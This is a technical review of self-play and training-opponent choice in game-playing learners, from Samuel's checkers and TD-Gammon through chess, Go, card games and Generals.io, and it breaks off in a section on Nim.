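*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, a 1959 paper by the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel, described a program that learned its evaluation function while it played. The function added up 16 weighted measures of the position, which the program chose from Samuel's list of 38. Samuel fixed one further term, the lead in pieces, by hand, and reversing its sign would have made the program learn to get better at losing all its pieces.

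The learning rule was an early form of temporal-difference learning. If the score rose from one turn to the next, the program increased the weight of the measures that had raised the earlier position's score.

At first a single version of the program learned while playing both sides, and Samuel calls these attempts relatively unsuccessful. He then split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. Each loss gave Alpha a black mark, and after three the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel thought of learning as a search for the highest peak in a landscape with many lower ones, and this drastic change could move Alpha off a lower peak where it was stuck.

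In a first series of 28 games against Beta, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. This score is a poor measure of Alpha's strength, because Beta inherited each improvement and so should keep winning about half the games however good both become. Some fairly good amateurs who played the program after its first 14 games agreed that it was "tricky but beatable". Alpha lost five of the last seven games, yet by then observers described the program as a better-than-average player. The weights were also unstable. At least 20 different measures had the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with the opposite sign.

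Samuel traced part of this instability to bad play by the opponent. When Beta blundered, Alpha's position suddenly improved, and the learning rule credited the measures that had favoured Alpha's earlier position. Samuel therefore made the corrections smaller after an unexpected gain than after an unexpected loss. He also slowed the replacement of measures and let Beta copy Alpha only after Alpha had won a majority of games. In a second series of 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel saw this as a sign of steadier learning but warned that the two series were not strictly comparable. Beta had copied Alpha less often, partly because of a programming error, and an outdated Beta is easier to beat.

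The program played the middle game well, but its openings were weak, and after 28 games it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

Samuel's program later faced stronger opponents. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967) reports that the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail and drew one hurried game over the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, beat later versions twice. The program drew five games and lost one against R. W. Nealey, the US blind checkers champion.

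However, the program that played Hellman had learned its weights from recorded games between masters, so those games did not test a self-taught evaluation. In about 150,000 positions, the program had compared its own ratings of the moves with the recorded move. Samuel preferred this method because the play was excellent from the start, and because the program could study 300 to 600 moves per minute instead of about one.

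Samuel also noticed that the masters who beat the program had all asked searching questions about how it worked, while good players who failed to win usually made no attempt to understand it. The masters may have won because they were stronger, but the observation fits the idea that an opponent gains by learning how a particular program plays.

### Backgammon: near parity with the experts

TD-Gammon learned backgammon from games against itself, using TD(λ). In the first experiments, Tesauro gave the network only the number of checkers on each point of the board, with no built-in knowledge of strategy. The best of these networks reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 training games. It was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and had won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

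The versions that played the world's best players had more help. From version 1.0 on, Tesauro added the inputs he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, which describe things experts look for. Version 2.0 also had much more training and searched one step deeper.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result (points) | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
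| 2.0 (1992) | Kent Goulding, Kit Woolsey, Joe Sylvester and others | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

An ordinary win counts for one point, but some wins count double, and the players can raise the stakes during a game. Robertie, a former world champion, trailed until the last game of the 40-game session, when he went ahead. Such matches are too short to show who is better. Even if every game were worth one point, luck alone would typically move the total of 40 games by about six points. But most commercial programs of the time lost well over a point per game to players of this class, and TD-Gammon clearly came much closer than that.

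The experts also judged individual moves. Woolsey thought TD-Gammon's positional judgement was far better than his own, especially in complex positions. He found its technique weaker when building up a home board after the two sides no longer had contact, and when bringing the last checkers home while the opponent still held a point there. In these simpler positions, a person can often calculate the better move. Robertie noted small errors in the endgame and in decisions about doubling the stakes.

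The doubling errors may have a separate cause. Tesauro left doubling out of the self-play training and added a formula that made doubling decisions from the network's estimates. These estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between many good and bad moves. This did little harm to the choice of moves, because the network misjudged similar positions by about the same amount. But a doubling decision depends on the estimate itself, so the errors affect it directly.

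TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which means leaving a checker exposed on a useful point in the hope of securing it next turn. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured "splitting" the two rearmost checkers instead. In a rollout, the program plays a position to the end thousands of times against itself with different dice. This estimates how well a move does in self-play, so it cannot show by itself that the move works against other opponents. But a few top players tried splitting against other people and had some notable tournament successes, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournaments.

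### What the dice contribute

Two copies of a chess program that always plays its top-rated move will repeat the same game until its weights change. In backgammon, two dice can produce 21 different rolls, so four turns allow 21^4, or about 194,000, sequences of rolls. Tesauro argued that this variety leads the learner to positions it would otherwise never see, where it may discover new strategies. In the error bound, the dice lower the mismatch factor because positions that an outsider might reach appear more often in training.

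Tesauro warned that without such variety, a program could explore a very narrow part of the game and develop a terrible strategy that still gives consistent results against itself. He mentioned that researchers had already found such problems in checkers and Go.

Tesauro gave two other reasons why backgammon suits self-play. Checkers move only forwards unless the opponent hits them, so even random players finish their games and the network always gets a result to learn from. The correct value of a position also tends to change gradually as the position changes, because it is an average over future rolls. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss, and such abrupt changes are harder for a network to learn.

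Dice add variety to self-play, but the program still chooses the plans, so positions that arise only from plans it rejects stay rare in training.

### A cruder method on the same game

If backgammon itself explains much of TD-Gammon's success, a far simpler learning method should also work there. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tried hill-climbing, which means making small random changes and keeping those that seem to help. They started with a network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, so it rated every position the same. Each round then went as follows:

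1. The program adds a little random noise to the weights of the current champion to make a challenger.
2. The two play pairs of games. Both games of a pair use the same dice rolls, but the players swap sides.
3. If the challenger wins at least three games out of four, the champion's weights move 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's. Otherwise nothing changes.

The small step in the third stage protects the champion against a novice that wins by luck. An earlier version that replaced the champion outright improved quickly but then became mediocre. Pollack and Blair also required more wins as training went on, first five out of six and later seven out of eight. The method learned only from who won, not from the program's estimates during a game.

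After 100,000 rounds, Pollack and Blair's champion won 40 per cent of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. PUBEVAL had taken no part in the champion's training. Pollack and Blair's best players won about 45 per cent. The results depended on when the program raised the standard for challengers. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same timetable for raising it, only one of the ten players was competitive. All ten were competitive once the program waited until more than 15 per cent of challengers were succeeding.

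Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had not been essential to Tesauro's early results. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that Pollack and Blair's players were substantially weaker than his 1992 networks, which he had now tested against PUBEVAL. He suggested that hill-climbing had found only a linear approximation to good play, in which each feature of the board has a fixed value regardless of the rest. The learning method therefore mattered for reaching a higher level, but even hill-climbing, a very crude method, had produced a respectable player without any outside opponent.

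Pollack and Blair did not think the dice alone explained this. Monopoly has dice too, but an early lead in property tends to grow until the other players have no chance. In backgammon, a single roll can reverse the game. In games between copies of their champion, they found that each side's chance of winning mostly stayed between 15 and 85 per cent while the two sides were in contact. Almost every decision could therefore still affect the result, so the program could learn from it.

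Pollack and Blair also described how self-play can stall in other games, in what they call a mediocre stable state. Two copies may settle into endless draws, take turns losing on purpose, or keep to one narrow style, so that neither exposes the other's weaknesses. Backgammon has no draws, and its dice make a narrow style hard to maintain, which plausibly helps self-play avoid this state. The experiment could not confirm this explanation, because Pollack and Blair did not run the same method on a game without dice.

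A further experiment tested whether a changing opponent was better than a fixed one. The champion and the challenger both played the same third network instead of each other, and the weights changed only if the champion lost all its games and the challenger won all of its own. In three versions of the experiment, the third network was a champion saved from the original run after 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 rounds. A fourth version, which used a copy of the current champion, produced the best results against PUBEVAL, averaged over four runs. Networks learned from the weakest fixed opponent early on but gained little from it later, while the strongest was so hard to beat that learning began very slowly. Pollack and Blair attributed the difference to self-play providing evenly matched opponents.

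### Go: adding randomness was not enough

Go has no dice, so a developer who wants variety in self-play has to add it. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (2001), in *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods*, did this on the small 9×9 board by having their program pick moves at random, with higher probabilities for moves it rated more highly. Its choices were almost entirely random at first and concentrated on the top-rated move as training went on.

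Adding random moves to self-play did not make Go as easy to learn as backgammon. A plain network with 40 hidden units needed 659,000 games of self-play to play slightly better than Wally, a weak program that was free to copy. Tesauro's network had reached a strong intermediate level in backgammon with less than a third as many games.

Schraudolph and colleagues partly blamed the network's design. A plain network has to learn separately what a pattern of stones means in each part of the board, and it has only one number to learn from, the final score. They built a network that applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole board and treats the two colours symmetrically. It also predicts which side will own each point at the end, as KataGo does. This network had fewer than 500 weights, and it narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games of self-play. The plain network had needed about 220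 times as many. Both networks trained only against copies of themselves, so the improvement came from the design.

The researchers then trained the same design against Wally instead. To keep the games even, they mixed random moves into Wally's play and reduced their share as the network improved. At first this network learned about as fast as the self-play network, but it soon did better both against Wally and against The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program it had not yet played in training.

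This advantage did not last. After about 2,000 games the network began to overfit, adapting to its training opponent at the expense of general skill, and its results against Many Faces got worse. The two published accounts differ on whether the self-play network also overfitted. *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, the original conference paper by Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, reported overfitting only in the network trained against Wally, while the longer 2001 account reported it in both. If the later account is right, the self-play network had become too specialised in playing itself.

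Schraudolph and colleagues point out that a network can learn to predict one way of playing in great detail without being able to play well in general. They cite Samuel, who found that his program should learn little from games it won, because its predictions might otherwise reflect the opponent's poor play.

When the researchers changed the training opponent to Many Faces, the network needed only 1,000 more games to learn to beat it reliably. Because the network had trained against Many Faces, this result does not show how it would have done against an unfamiliar program of the same strength. Many Faces was also playing at level 2 or 3 out of 20, which essentially switched off its ability to look ahead.

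### Chess: 308 games against strangers

*Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2000) describes KnightCap, a chess program that learned from games against people and other programs on a public internet chess server. Its developers avoided self-play because they expected the program to settle too early on a poor evaluation. Their learning rule, TDLeaf(λ), applies TD(λ) to the positions at the end of the best line that the search finds, instead of the positions reached in the game.

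KnightCap started with values for the pieces and with all its other weights set to zero. It avoided short-term tactical mistakes but could not recognize good positions. After 25 games without learning, its rating was about 1650, the level of a decent club player. Baxter and colleagues then switched on the learning, and the rating rose to 2150, the level of a human master, in 308 games over three days. Two repetitions reached a similar level, although one took nearly twice as many games, partly because the program had too little memory.

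Baxter and colleagues faced the same problem with blunders that Samuel had. An evaluation can rise from one move to the next simply because the opponent has made a mistake, and a program that learns from such rises will come to expect mistakes. The team therefore ignored any rise unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move.

For comparison, they trained another version by self-play from the same starting weights. It played 600 games, almost twice as many as the internet-trained version had, and then scored 11 per cent against that version in a 100-game match with learning switched off. To test how much the starting weights mattered, they ran another experiment in which every weight began at the value of a pawn, so a queen initially counted the same as a knight.

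| Starting weights | Training opponents | Training games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece values, all else zero | Players on the internet server | 308 | Rating rose from 1650 to 2150 |
| Every weight equal to a pawn | Players on the internet server | More than 1,000 | Rating rose from about 1250 to about 1550 |
| Piece values, all else zero | Itself | 600 | Scored 11 per cent against the internet-trained version |

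Under the Elo formula, a score of 11 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 360 rating points. If the internet-trained version was still at about 2150, the self-play version would have been near 1790. Both had started at 1650, so self-play may have improved its play. The estimate is rough because it comes from results against a single opponent.

Baxter and colleagues thought that the opponents' moves had helped KnightCap by leading it into positions that it misjudged. A stronger player could force it into such positions and win. Self-play also produces positions that the program misjudges, but these are less likely to matter against other strong players.

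They also listed reasons for the fast progress other than the outsiders' moves themselves. Because most weights started at zero, even small changes had large effects on how the program ranked positions with equal material. The initial piece values put it close to good settings, and the slow progress of the run without them supports this. The opponents also became stronger as KnightCap did, since most people on the server preferred to play someone of similar strength. This gave KnightCap much the same steady supply of suitable opponents that Pollack and Blair considered an advantage of self-play.

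Lack of variety might explain the 11 per cent score. The piece values cannot, because both versions started with them. KnightCap chose its moves without any randomness, so many of its self-play games were nearly the same. It also played only 600 of them, compared with TD-Gammon's several hundred thousand. In *KnightCap*, the conference version of the study, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (1999) mention random moves as another way to add variety, though they expected to learn more from real opponents. They also cite Beal and Smith, who had used self-play with some random moves to learn piece values. Within 2,000 games this produced values at least as good as the traditional ones, but Beal and Smith did not test them against players on the internet.

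In backgammon, by contrast, self-play prepared one program well enough for a broad mix of unfamiliar opponents. In the longer paper, Baxter and colleagues used LGammon, a program by Mark Land that had learned by self-play with the help of some hand-made features. Its rating on a public backgammon server ranged from 1600 to 1680, while the average player had about 1500.

Training against outsiders had limits too. KnightCap's rating levelled off at around 2150, mainly because it had no prepared openings and kept playing the same weak lines. Later, with a method for learning openings, it reached 2400 to 2500 on another server, where ratings ran about 200 points higher, and often beat International Masters in fast games. But programs that searched more deeply still routinely crushed it, and Baxter and colleagues doubted that any change to the evaluation function could easily fix this.

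## Does the choice of training opponents decide how well the evaluation carries over?

The chess program KnightCap learned more from playing opponents on the internet than from playing itself, while self-play alone took backgammon programs to a high level. But these programs differed in much more than their opponents. Later experiments held more of the design fixed and mainly varied the training opponents. The choice of opponent usually made a difference, but no kind was best in every game. Agents that did best against one group of unfamiliar opponents could also do badly against another.

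### Measuring carry-over

An evaluation can carry over to some opponents and not to others, so a measurement has to state which opponents count. Chong, Tiño and Yao (2008), in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, define the generalisation of a strategy $i$ as its expected result against opponents drawn from a stated population:

$$G_i=\mathbb{E}_{j\sim P}\,[\,G_i(j)\,]$$

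Here $G_i(j)$ is the result of $i$ against opponent $j$, and $P$ gives the probability of drawing each opponent. Most populations are far too large to play through, so Chong and colleagues draw $N$ opponents at random and take the average result, $\hat G_i$, as an estimate. Chebyshev's inequality, a general theorem about random quantities, limits how often this estimate is badly wrong:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat G_i-G_i|\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\frac{R^2}{4N\varepsilon^2}$$

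$R$ is the distance between the best and the worst possible result. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the win rate measured against a sample of 1,000 opponents has at most a 10 per cent chance of being off by five percentage points or more. This limit is the same for tic-tac-toe and Go, and for any learning method. A follow-up from the same group, *Improving generalization performance in co-evolutionary learning*, calls these limits unnecessarily loose, so a smaller sample may often be enough.

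$N$ is the number of opponents. A developer who plays 10,000 games against each of four programs learns the results against those four very precisely, but with $N = 4$ the formula cannot rule out an error of 25 percentage points for the whole population. The formula also assumes that the opponents were drawn at random, and developers tend to test against whatever programs are available.

The choice of population also matters, because many strategies in a game may be poor and an average over all of them mostly rewards beating weak players. So Chong and colleagues also built a sample of good opponents by taking the best strategy from each of several very large random batches. Their learned strategies did worse against this sample than against random opponents.

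Chong and colleagues tried the measure on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores more in a round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. If strategies depend only on the previous round, there are just 32 of them, so the exact value of $G_i$ could be computed. In each generation, 20 strategies played one another, and the better half survived and produced altered copies. Over 300 generations, the share of all strategies that the best member beat fell from about 52 per cent to 19 per cent, averaged over 30 runs. The population had drifted towards unconditional cooperation, a strategy that does well among cooperators but never scores more than its opponent.

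Part of this drop arises because it is measured in wins, while the training rewarded points. Average points per round fell only from 3.06 to 2.81. By either measure, though, training the strategies against one another made them worse against the full population. When players could choose among three levels of cooperation, average points hardly changed. The strategies were simple tables of replies, not evaluation functions.

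### Ratings that rise among copies

Developers often track self-play with Elo ratings computed from games between versions of the same program. Under the Elo formula, the expected score of player $i$ against player $j$ is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their ratings. If each new version scores 64 per cent against the one before it, its rating is about 100 points higher, and the eleventh version stands 1,000 points above the first. The formula then predicts that the eleventh scores 99.7 per cent against the first. This prediction fails if part of each gain comes from learning the previous version's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, such a chain of matches would raise the rating for ever while the program went round in a circle.

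Matches between all the versions would reveal the circle, but not a weakness that all versions share, because no version can win points by exploiting it. KataGo's project site gives a similar reason for its warning that its ratings may be slightly inflated.

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of progress can diverge. Its agents play Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game in which a player who draws the Exploding Kitten without a Defuse card loses. In one run, an agent trained for 1.25 million games, and by the end about 70 per cent of its games were against frozen copies of itself. A playoff then matched 20 agents from several runs. Each pair played 2,000 games, and the agent that won more than half of them won the match. Nine of the 20 agents were versions saved during the 1.25-million-game run. The table shows six of these nine, with their win rates against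 four outside opponents: two language models (Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B), a player that moves at random and a rule-based bot.

| Training games | Playoff matches (won–lost) | Against the language models | Against the random player | Against the rule-based bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 8–11 | 89.2% | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| 500,000 | 8–11 | 88.5% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| 750,000 | 15–4 | 90.0% | 88.6% | 93.7% |
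| 870,000 | 19–0 | 92.2% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 15–4 | 86.2% | 89.6% | 93.4% |
| 1,250,000 | 17–2 | 88.0% | 89.2% | 94.3% |

Between 250,000 games and the end of training, the agent went from losing most of its playoff matches to winning nearly all of them, but it gained only about two percentage points against the rule-based bot and showed no clear gain against the other outside opponents. Luck in the game did not prevent larger gains, because agents from another run beat the random player about 94 per cent of the time and the bot about 97 per cent. The playoff included 11 agents from other runs as well as copies of this one, but all of them had learned in broadly similar ways.

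Ananda Kumar's agents learn policies. Osman and Mańdziuk, in *TD-GAC*, found a similar gap with an evaluation function. They worked on give-away checkers, in which a player wins by losing all their pieces or running out of legal moves. The function was a weighted sum of 22 features of the position, and temporal-difference learning adjusted the weights. Ten learners went through three stages of 10,000 games each:

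1. In the first stage, each learner played 25 opponents with random weights.
2. In the second, it played 20 opponents with weights from the first stage's learners and five with random weights.
3. In the third, all 25 opponents used weights from the second stage's learners.

Every 250 games, Osman and Mańdziuk tested the learners on 200 unseen opponents, 100 with random weights and 100 strong ones from another experiment. During the third stage, learners that used TDLeaf(λ) and learned from both wins and losses improved from 47.0 to 53.9 per cent against their training opponents. Against the strong unseen opponents, they had scored 56.0 per cent at the end of the second stage but stayed at about 50 per cent throughout the third.

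Learners that used TD(λ) and learned only from draws and losses held up better. Their score against the strong unseen opponents was 50.0 per cent after the first stage, 54.8 per cent after the second and 54.6 per cent after the third. Training against opponents that had already learned something apparently helped more than training against random ones, but a second round of it added nothing. Osman and Mańdziuk suggest that the learners were overtrained or that the opponents in the third stage were too much alike. The third stage was also the only one without random opponents, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of that from the effect of longer training.

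### From one copy to a league

A program that trains against its current copy always has an evenly matched opponent, which takes no extra work to provide. But once the program gives up a style of play, it stops practising against that style. Training against earlier copies keeps old styles in the games, as in fictitious play, but the program then plays many games against opponents it already beats. A fixed expert leads the program into sensible positions from the start, but always the kind that expert prefers.

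Two large projects of the late 2010s trained against more than the current copy of the agent. One, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a computer game between two teams of five. According to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), it trained against both its current policy and a pool of past versions, and the choice of past versions adapted during training. It did not learn from human games, but its designers supplied frequent hand-made rewards during play, so its superhuman results do not show how much the past versions contributed.

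AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, trained in a league with three kinds of agents. The main agents were meant to play well in general, main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole pool. This addresses the problem of an agent relying on a trap that copies of itself don't refute. An exploiter wins by finding the refutation, even if it plays poorly otherwise, and the main agents then lose games until they stop setting the trap.

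AlphaStar chose opponents by a method called prioritised fictitious self-play, which Ananda Kumar used on a much smaller scale. In the card-game version, training repeats these steps:

1. For each member of the pool, the program computes its own average score $x$ over their last 50 games, where 0 means that it lost them all and 1 that it won them all.
2. It gives the member the weight $x(1-x)$, or 0.01 if that is larger. An opponent it beats half the time gets 0.25, and one it beats nine times in ten gets 0.09.
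3. In 70 per cent of cases it draws the next opponent in proportion to these weights. In the rest, every member has the same chance.
4. It plays 64 games against that opponent and learns from them.
5. After every 10,000 games, a frozen copy of the program joins the pool and stays there.

The weights favour opponents of similar strength, but only opponents in the pool can be selected. Ananda Kumar's league had no exploiters, so training could reveal a weakness only if an existing member happened to exploit it.

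### Replacing the copy with an expert

*Toward an Ideal Trainer* (Epstein, 1994) reports drawbacks in several kinds of trainer. Adding variety through random choices was unreliable preparation, and a program in charge of its own training may overlook important situations. The best results came from combining expert guidance with the program's own practice, and Epstein recommended training at many levels of play.

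*Learning to Play Board Games using Temporal Difference Methods* (Wiering, Patist and Mannen, 2005) compares three ways of training the same small network to evaluate backgammon positions: playing itself, playing an expert program, and watching the expert play itself. The table gives the network's score against the expert in test games, averaged over five runs, where 0.5 means equal strength.

| Training games | Playing itself | Playing the expert | Watching the expert |
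|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Training against the expert gave at most a small early advantage over self-play. In longer runs, both methods were at about 0.48 after about 175,000 games. However, a larger network with nine specialised parts learned best by playing the expert, at least over the first 15,000 games.

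Watching was the slowest method even though every game was of high quality. Wiering and colleagues explain that a spectator never gets to try the moves it prefers. If it overrates a move that experts avoid, no game in its training data corrects the mistake. This is a practical example of what Cui and Du proved about records of perfect play. Watching can still be worthwhile where games are slow to produce. In chess, Wiering and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 recorded games in seven hours, and estimated that self-play with look-ahead would have produced only about 80 games in that time.

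The test favoured the learners that had trained against the expert, because the expert was also the test opponent. Self-play still kept up with them, which is a good result for self-play. But it is weak evidence about other opponents, because the expert was itself the product of more than a million games of self-play, with the same kind of evaluation. Only the expert was tested against an outside program. It won 29 of 60 games against BGBlitz, which had won the computer olympiad in 2002 and 2003, but lost by 51 points to 71 once doubled stakes were included. Sixty games of backgammon are too few to show which program was better.

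A recent experiment went further and found that a program could prepare for a fixed opponent better by playing itself than by playing that opponent. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) trained agents on Big 2, a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Some agents learned a policy with PPO, a standard method that makes moves more likely if they turned out better than expected. Others used Monte Carlo Q-learning, which estimates the final score after each possible play and so learns an evaluation function. Each agent trained against copies of itself, its own earlier versions, or a rule-based player called Smart.

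The table shows how often the agents won against three copies of Smart or three copies of Greedy, a simpler player that was not among the training opponents. In a four-player game, an agent exactly as strong as its opponents would be expected to win 25 per cent of the time.

| Training opponents | Policy, against Greedy | Policy, against Smart | Evaluation, against Greedy | Evaluation, against Smart |
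|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current copies | 64.8% | 43.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Earlier copies | 61.6% | 40.6% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Smart only | 55.4% | 37.8% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Even against Smart, agents trained against current copies of themselves did better than agents trained against Smart. Patwa's explanation is that Smart has no randomness and keeps leading the game into the same kinds of situations, while a copy improves along with the learner. Earlier copies offer more variety, but the learner then spends part of a short training run on opponents it has already surpassed.

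The gap between current and earlier copies is small enough that it may be due to chance. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so two figures can differ by about four percentage points by chance alone, and Patwa trained each agent only once. Much of self-play's lead over training against Smart could come from having more decisions to learn from. In self-play the learner controls and learns from all four seats, but against Smart it has only one, so self-play gave it roughly four times as many decisions over the same number of games.

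### Adding outsiders to the copies

Ananda Kumar kept the copies and made sure the program also played other opponents. Two of the training recipes, A and A-plus, used the same pool of frozen copies and 30 fixed opponents, which included agents trained with other methods, the rule-based bot and the random player. The only difference was that A-plus made 40 per cent of its draws from the fixed opponents alone. Games against the fixed opponents made up 94 per cent of A-plus's training at the start and almost 60 per cent at the end. B-grpo, the recipe behind the run in the table of saved versions, did not reserve draws for fixed opponents and also used a different set of them.

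| Recipe | Language models' win rate against it | Win rate against the random player | Win rate against the rule-based bot | Average rank in the playoff of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| A | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

A-plus was the hardest recipe for all four outside opponents to beat, yet its three agents came 16th, 17th and last in the playoff. Across the 20 agents, rank in the playoff was almost unrelated to rank against the language models, with a correlation of −0.12. The playoff order also depended on how matches were scored. One agent lost 11 of its 19 matches but had the second-highest rating, because it won by large margins and lost by small ones.

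The results do not cleanly separate the effect of familiarity from that of strength, because the new opponents varied in strength. Outside the playoff, only the language models were new to A-plus, which had trained against the random player and the rule-based bot. The language models were weak. Qwen won exactly half its games against the random player, and Gemma won 66 per cent. In the playoff, most of A-plus's opponents were strong agents from runs it had never met. A-plus did better against the weak new opponents than against the strong ones.

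The playoff ranks also make the agents look further apart than they were. The champion won every match but only 54.5 per cent of its games. Win rates against the language models varied more, from 82.5 to 92.8 per cent. Each recipe was run with only one random seed, so repeating the experiment might change the order. Ananda Kumar suggests that games against copies train an agent to beat strong players that play like it, while fixed opponents prepare it for unfamiliar play, but did not test this by varying the 40 per cent.

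### A ladder leader that played only itself

Straka and colleagues trained an agent for Generals.io by having it play only against its current version, not a population of opponents. In this online strategy game, two players spread their armies over a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and win by capturing the opponent's general. The agent started from random play and was rewarded only for the final result, without human games or hints about good play. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

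The agent then played on the game's public ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games, and 69.6 per cent of those against people in the highest rating group. Its record was 189–67 against the player the community regards as the best ever, and 32–18 against another of the top two humans. It also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, an elaborate hand-written bot.

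None of these opponents were used in training, so the ladder is a much stronger test of carry-over than games between copies. Many were also very good, unlike the language models in Exploding Kittens. In 256 games, a top player had plenty of chances to find a simple trick and repeat it. However, nobody trained a program to beat the agent, and the ladder measures its average result, not its exploitability.

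The comparison with an earlier bot, zero v3, is limited evidence about the effect of training opponents. That bot had learned from human games, received extra rewards during play and trained in a population of three models. The new agent beat it in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure. But the new agent's simulator also ran 78 times as many game steps per second on the same processor, and thousands of times as many on a graphics card. The extra practice alone may explain the difference.

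Although the agent had no population of opponents, it did keep a trace of its past. During training, the program maintained a running average of its weights:

$$\bar\theta_t=0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+0.001\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the latest weights, and the average $\bar\theta_t$ covers roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. The agent played on the ladder with the averaged weights. Straka and colleagues think that averaging may preserve good replies to styles that the latest copy no longer meets. In direct games from round 4,000 on, the averaged version led the latest one by a mean of 65 Elo points, or a score of about 59 per cent. But both players were versions of the same agent, so these games cannot show that averaging helps against outsiders. Averaging weights resembles fictitious play, but fictitious play averages the players' choices, and its guarantee does not extend to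 an average of network weights.

Straka and colleagues also cite a large study by Rudolph and others that measured exploitability in standard test games with hidden information. A carefully tuned generic learning method did as well as or better than methods that build up a population of opponents. Unlike the ladder, exploitability measures performance against the worst-case opponent, but the result may not hold in larger games.

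### What could reconcile the results

How well the evaluation carries over may depend heavily on whether other opponents replace copies of the agent in training or are added alongside them. The Big 2 agents that trained against Smart never played copies of themselves. A-plus still played about 40 per cent of its late games against frozen copies of itself, so it faced some opponents near its own level as well as other styles of play. No one has compared the two designs in the same game.

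Weak and strong outsiders also test different abilities. To score highly against a weak player, a program has to exploit many kinds of mistakes, including ones its copies never make. Against a strong player, it mainly has to avoid its own mistakes, and playing a copy that improves along with it is good practice for that. If so, A-plus's success against language models is consistent with the Generals.io agent's success against expert humans after training only against itself. The playoff result also fits this explanation, since the recipe with more games against copies did better.

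Variety built into the game explains some of the differences. KnightCap's games against itself were nearly all alike, while Big 2 deals new hands and Generals.io creates a new map each game. But the training opponents still mattered in Exploding Kittens, which also shuffles its deck.

The amount of training could also matter. Patwa suggests that the variety of earlier copies may make an agent more robust in longer runs. The Generals.io agent trained for much longer and did well without earlier copies, but Straka and colleagues did not report a version that also trained against them, so adding them might have improved it further.

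Only part of this evidence concerns evaluation functions. The backgammon and give-away checkers programs chose moves by evaluating positions, and the Monte Carlo agents in Big 2 did so by evaluating each possible play. The other Big 2 agents and the Generals.io agent learned a policy and used a value head only during training, to assess whether a move had turned out better than expected. The 20 agents in the Exploding Kittens playoff had no value head. A policy can choose good moves against unfamiliar opponents even if the value head's estimates of the chance of winning are wrong, so the ladder results do not show that the Generals.io agent's estimates were accurate in its games against people.

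## How accurate is the evaluation outside games between equal copies?

A program can win nearly all its games with an evaluation function that is wrong about many positions, because search corrects some of the errors and the rest are in positions that never come up in its games. Researchers measure the errors directly in small games and endgames for which a solver has computed the correct result. These tests compare the program with perfect play, so they don't show how well its estimates predict results between unequal players, where even a correct evaluation of the position can predict the winner poorly.

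### Champions and experts in Nim

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) distinguishes two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, if necessary by steering the game towards positions it knows. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

One of their examples comes from Nim, in which players take matches from piles and whoever takes the last match wins. The game starts with one pile of two matches and, for example, a hundred piles of one. The first player wins by taking the whole pile of two. Every later move removes exactly one match, so neither player can make a mistake, and a program only has to memorise that first move to be a champion. An expert must also handle positions where the pile of two remains, and the right move then depends on whether the number of single matches is odd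 or even.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven piles, where the piles started with 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 matches and so on. Nim has an exact rule for telling won positions from lost ones, so they could check whether the value head gave won positions a positive number and lost positions a negative one. They checked every position of the five-pile game and 10,000 random positions from each larger game.

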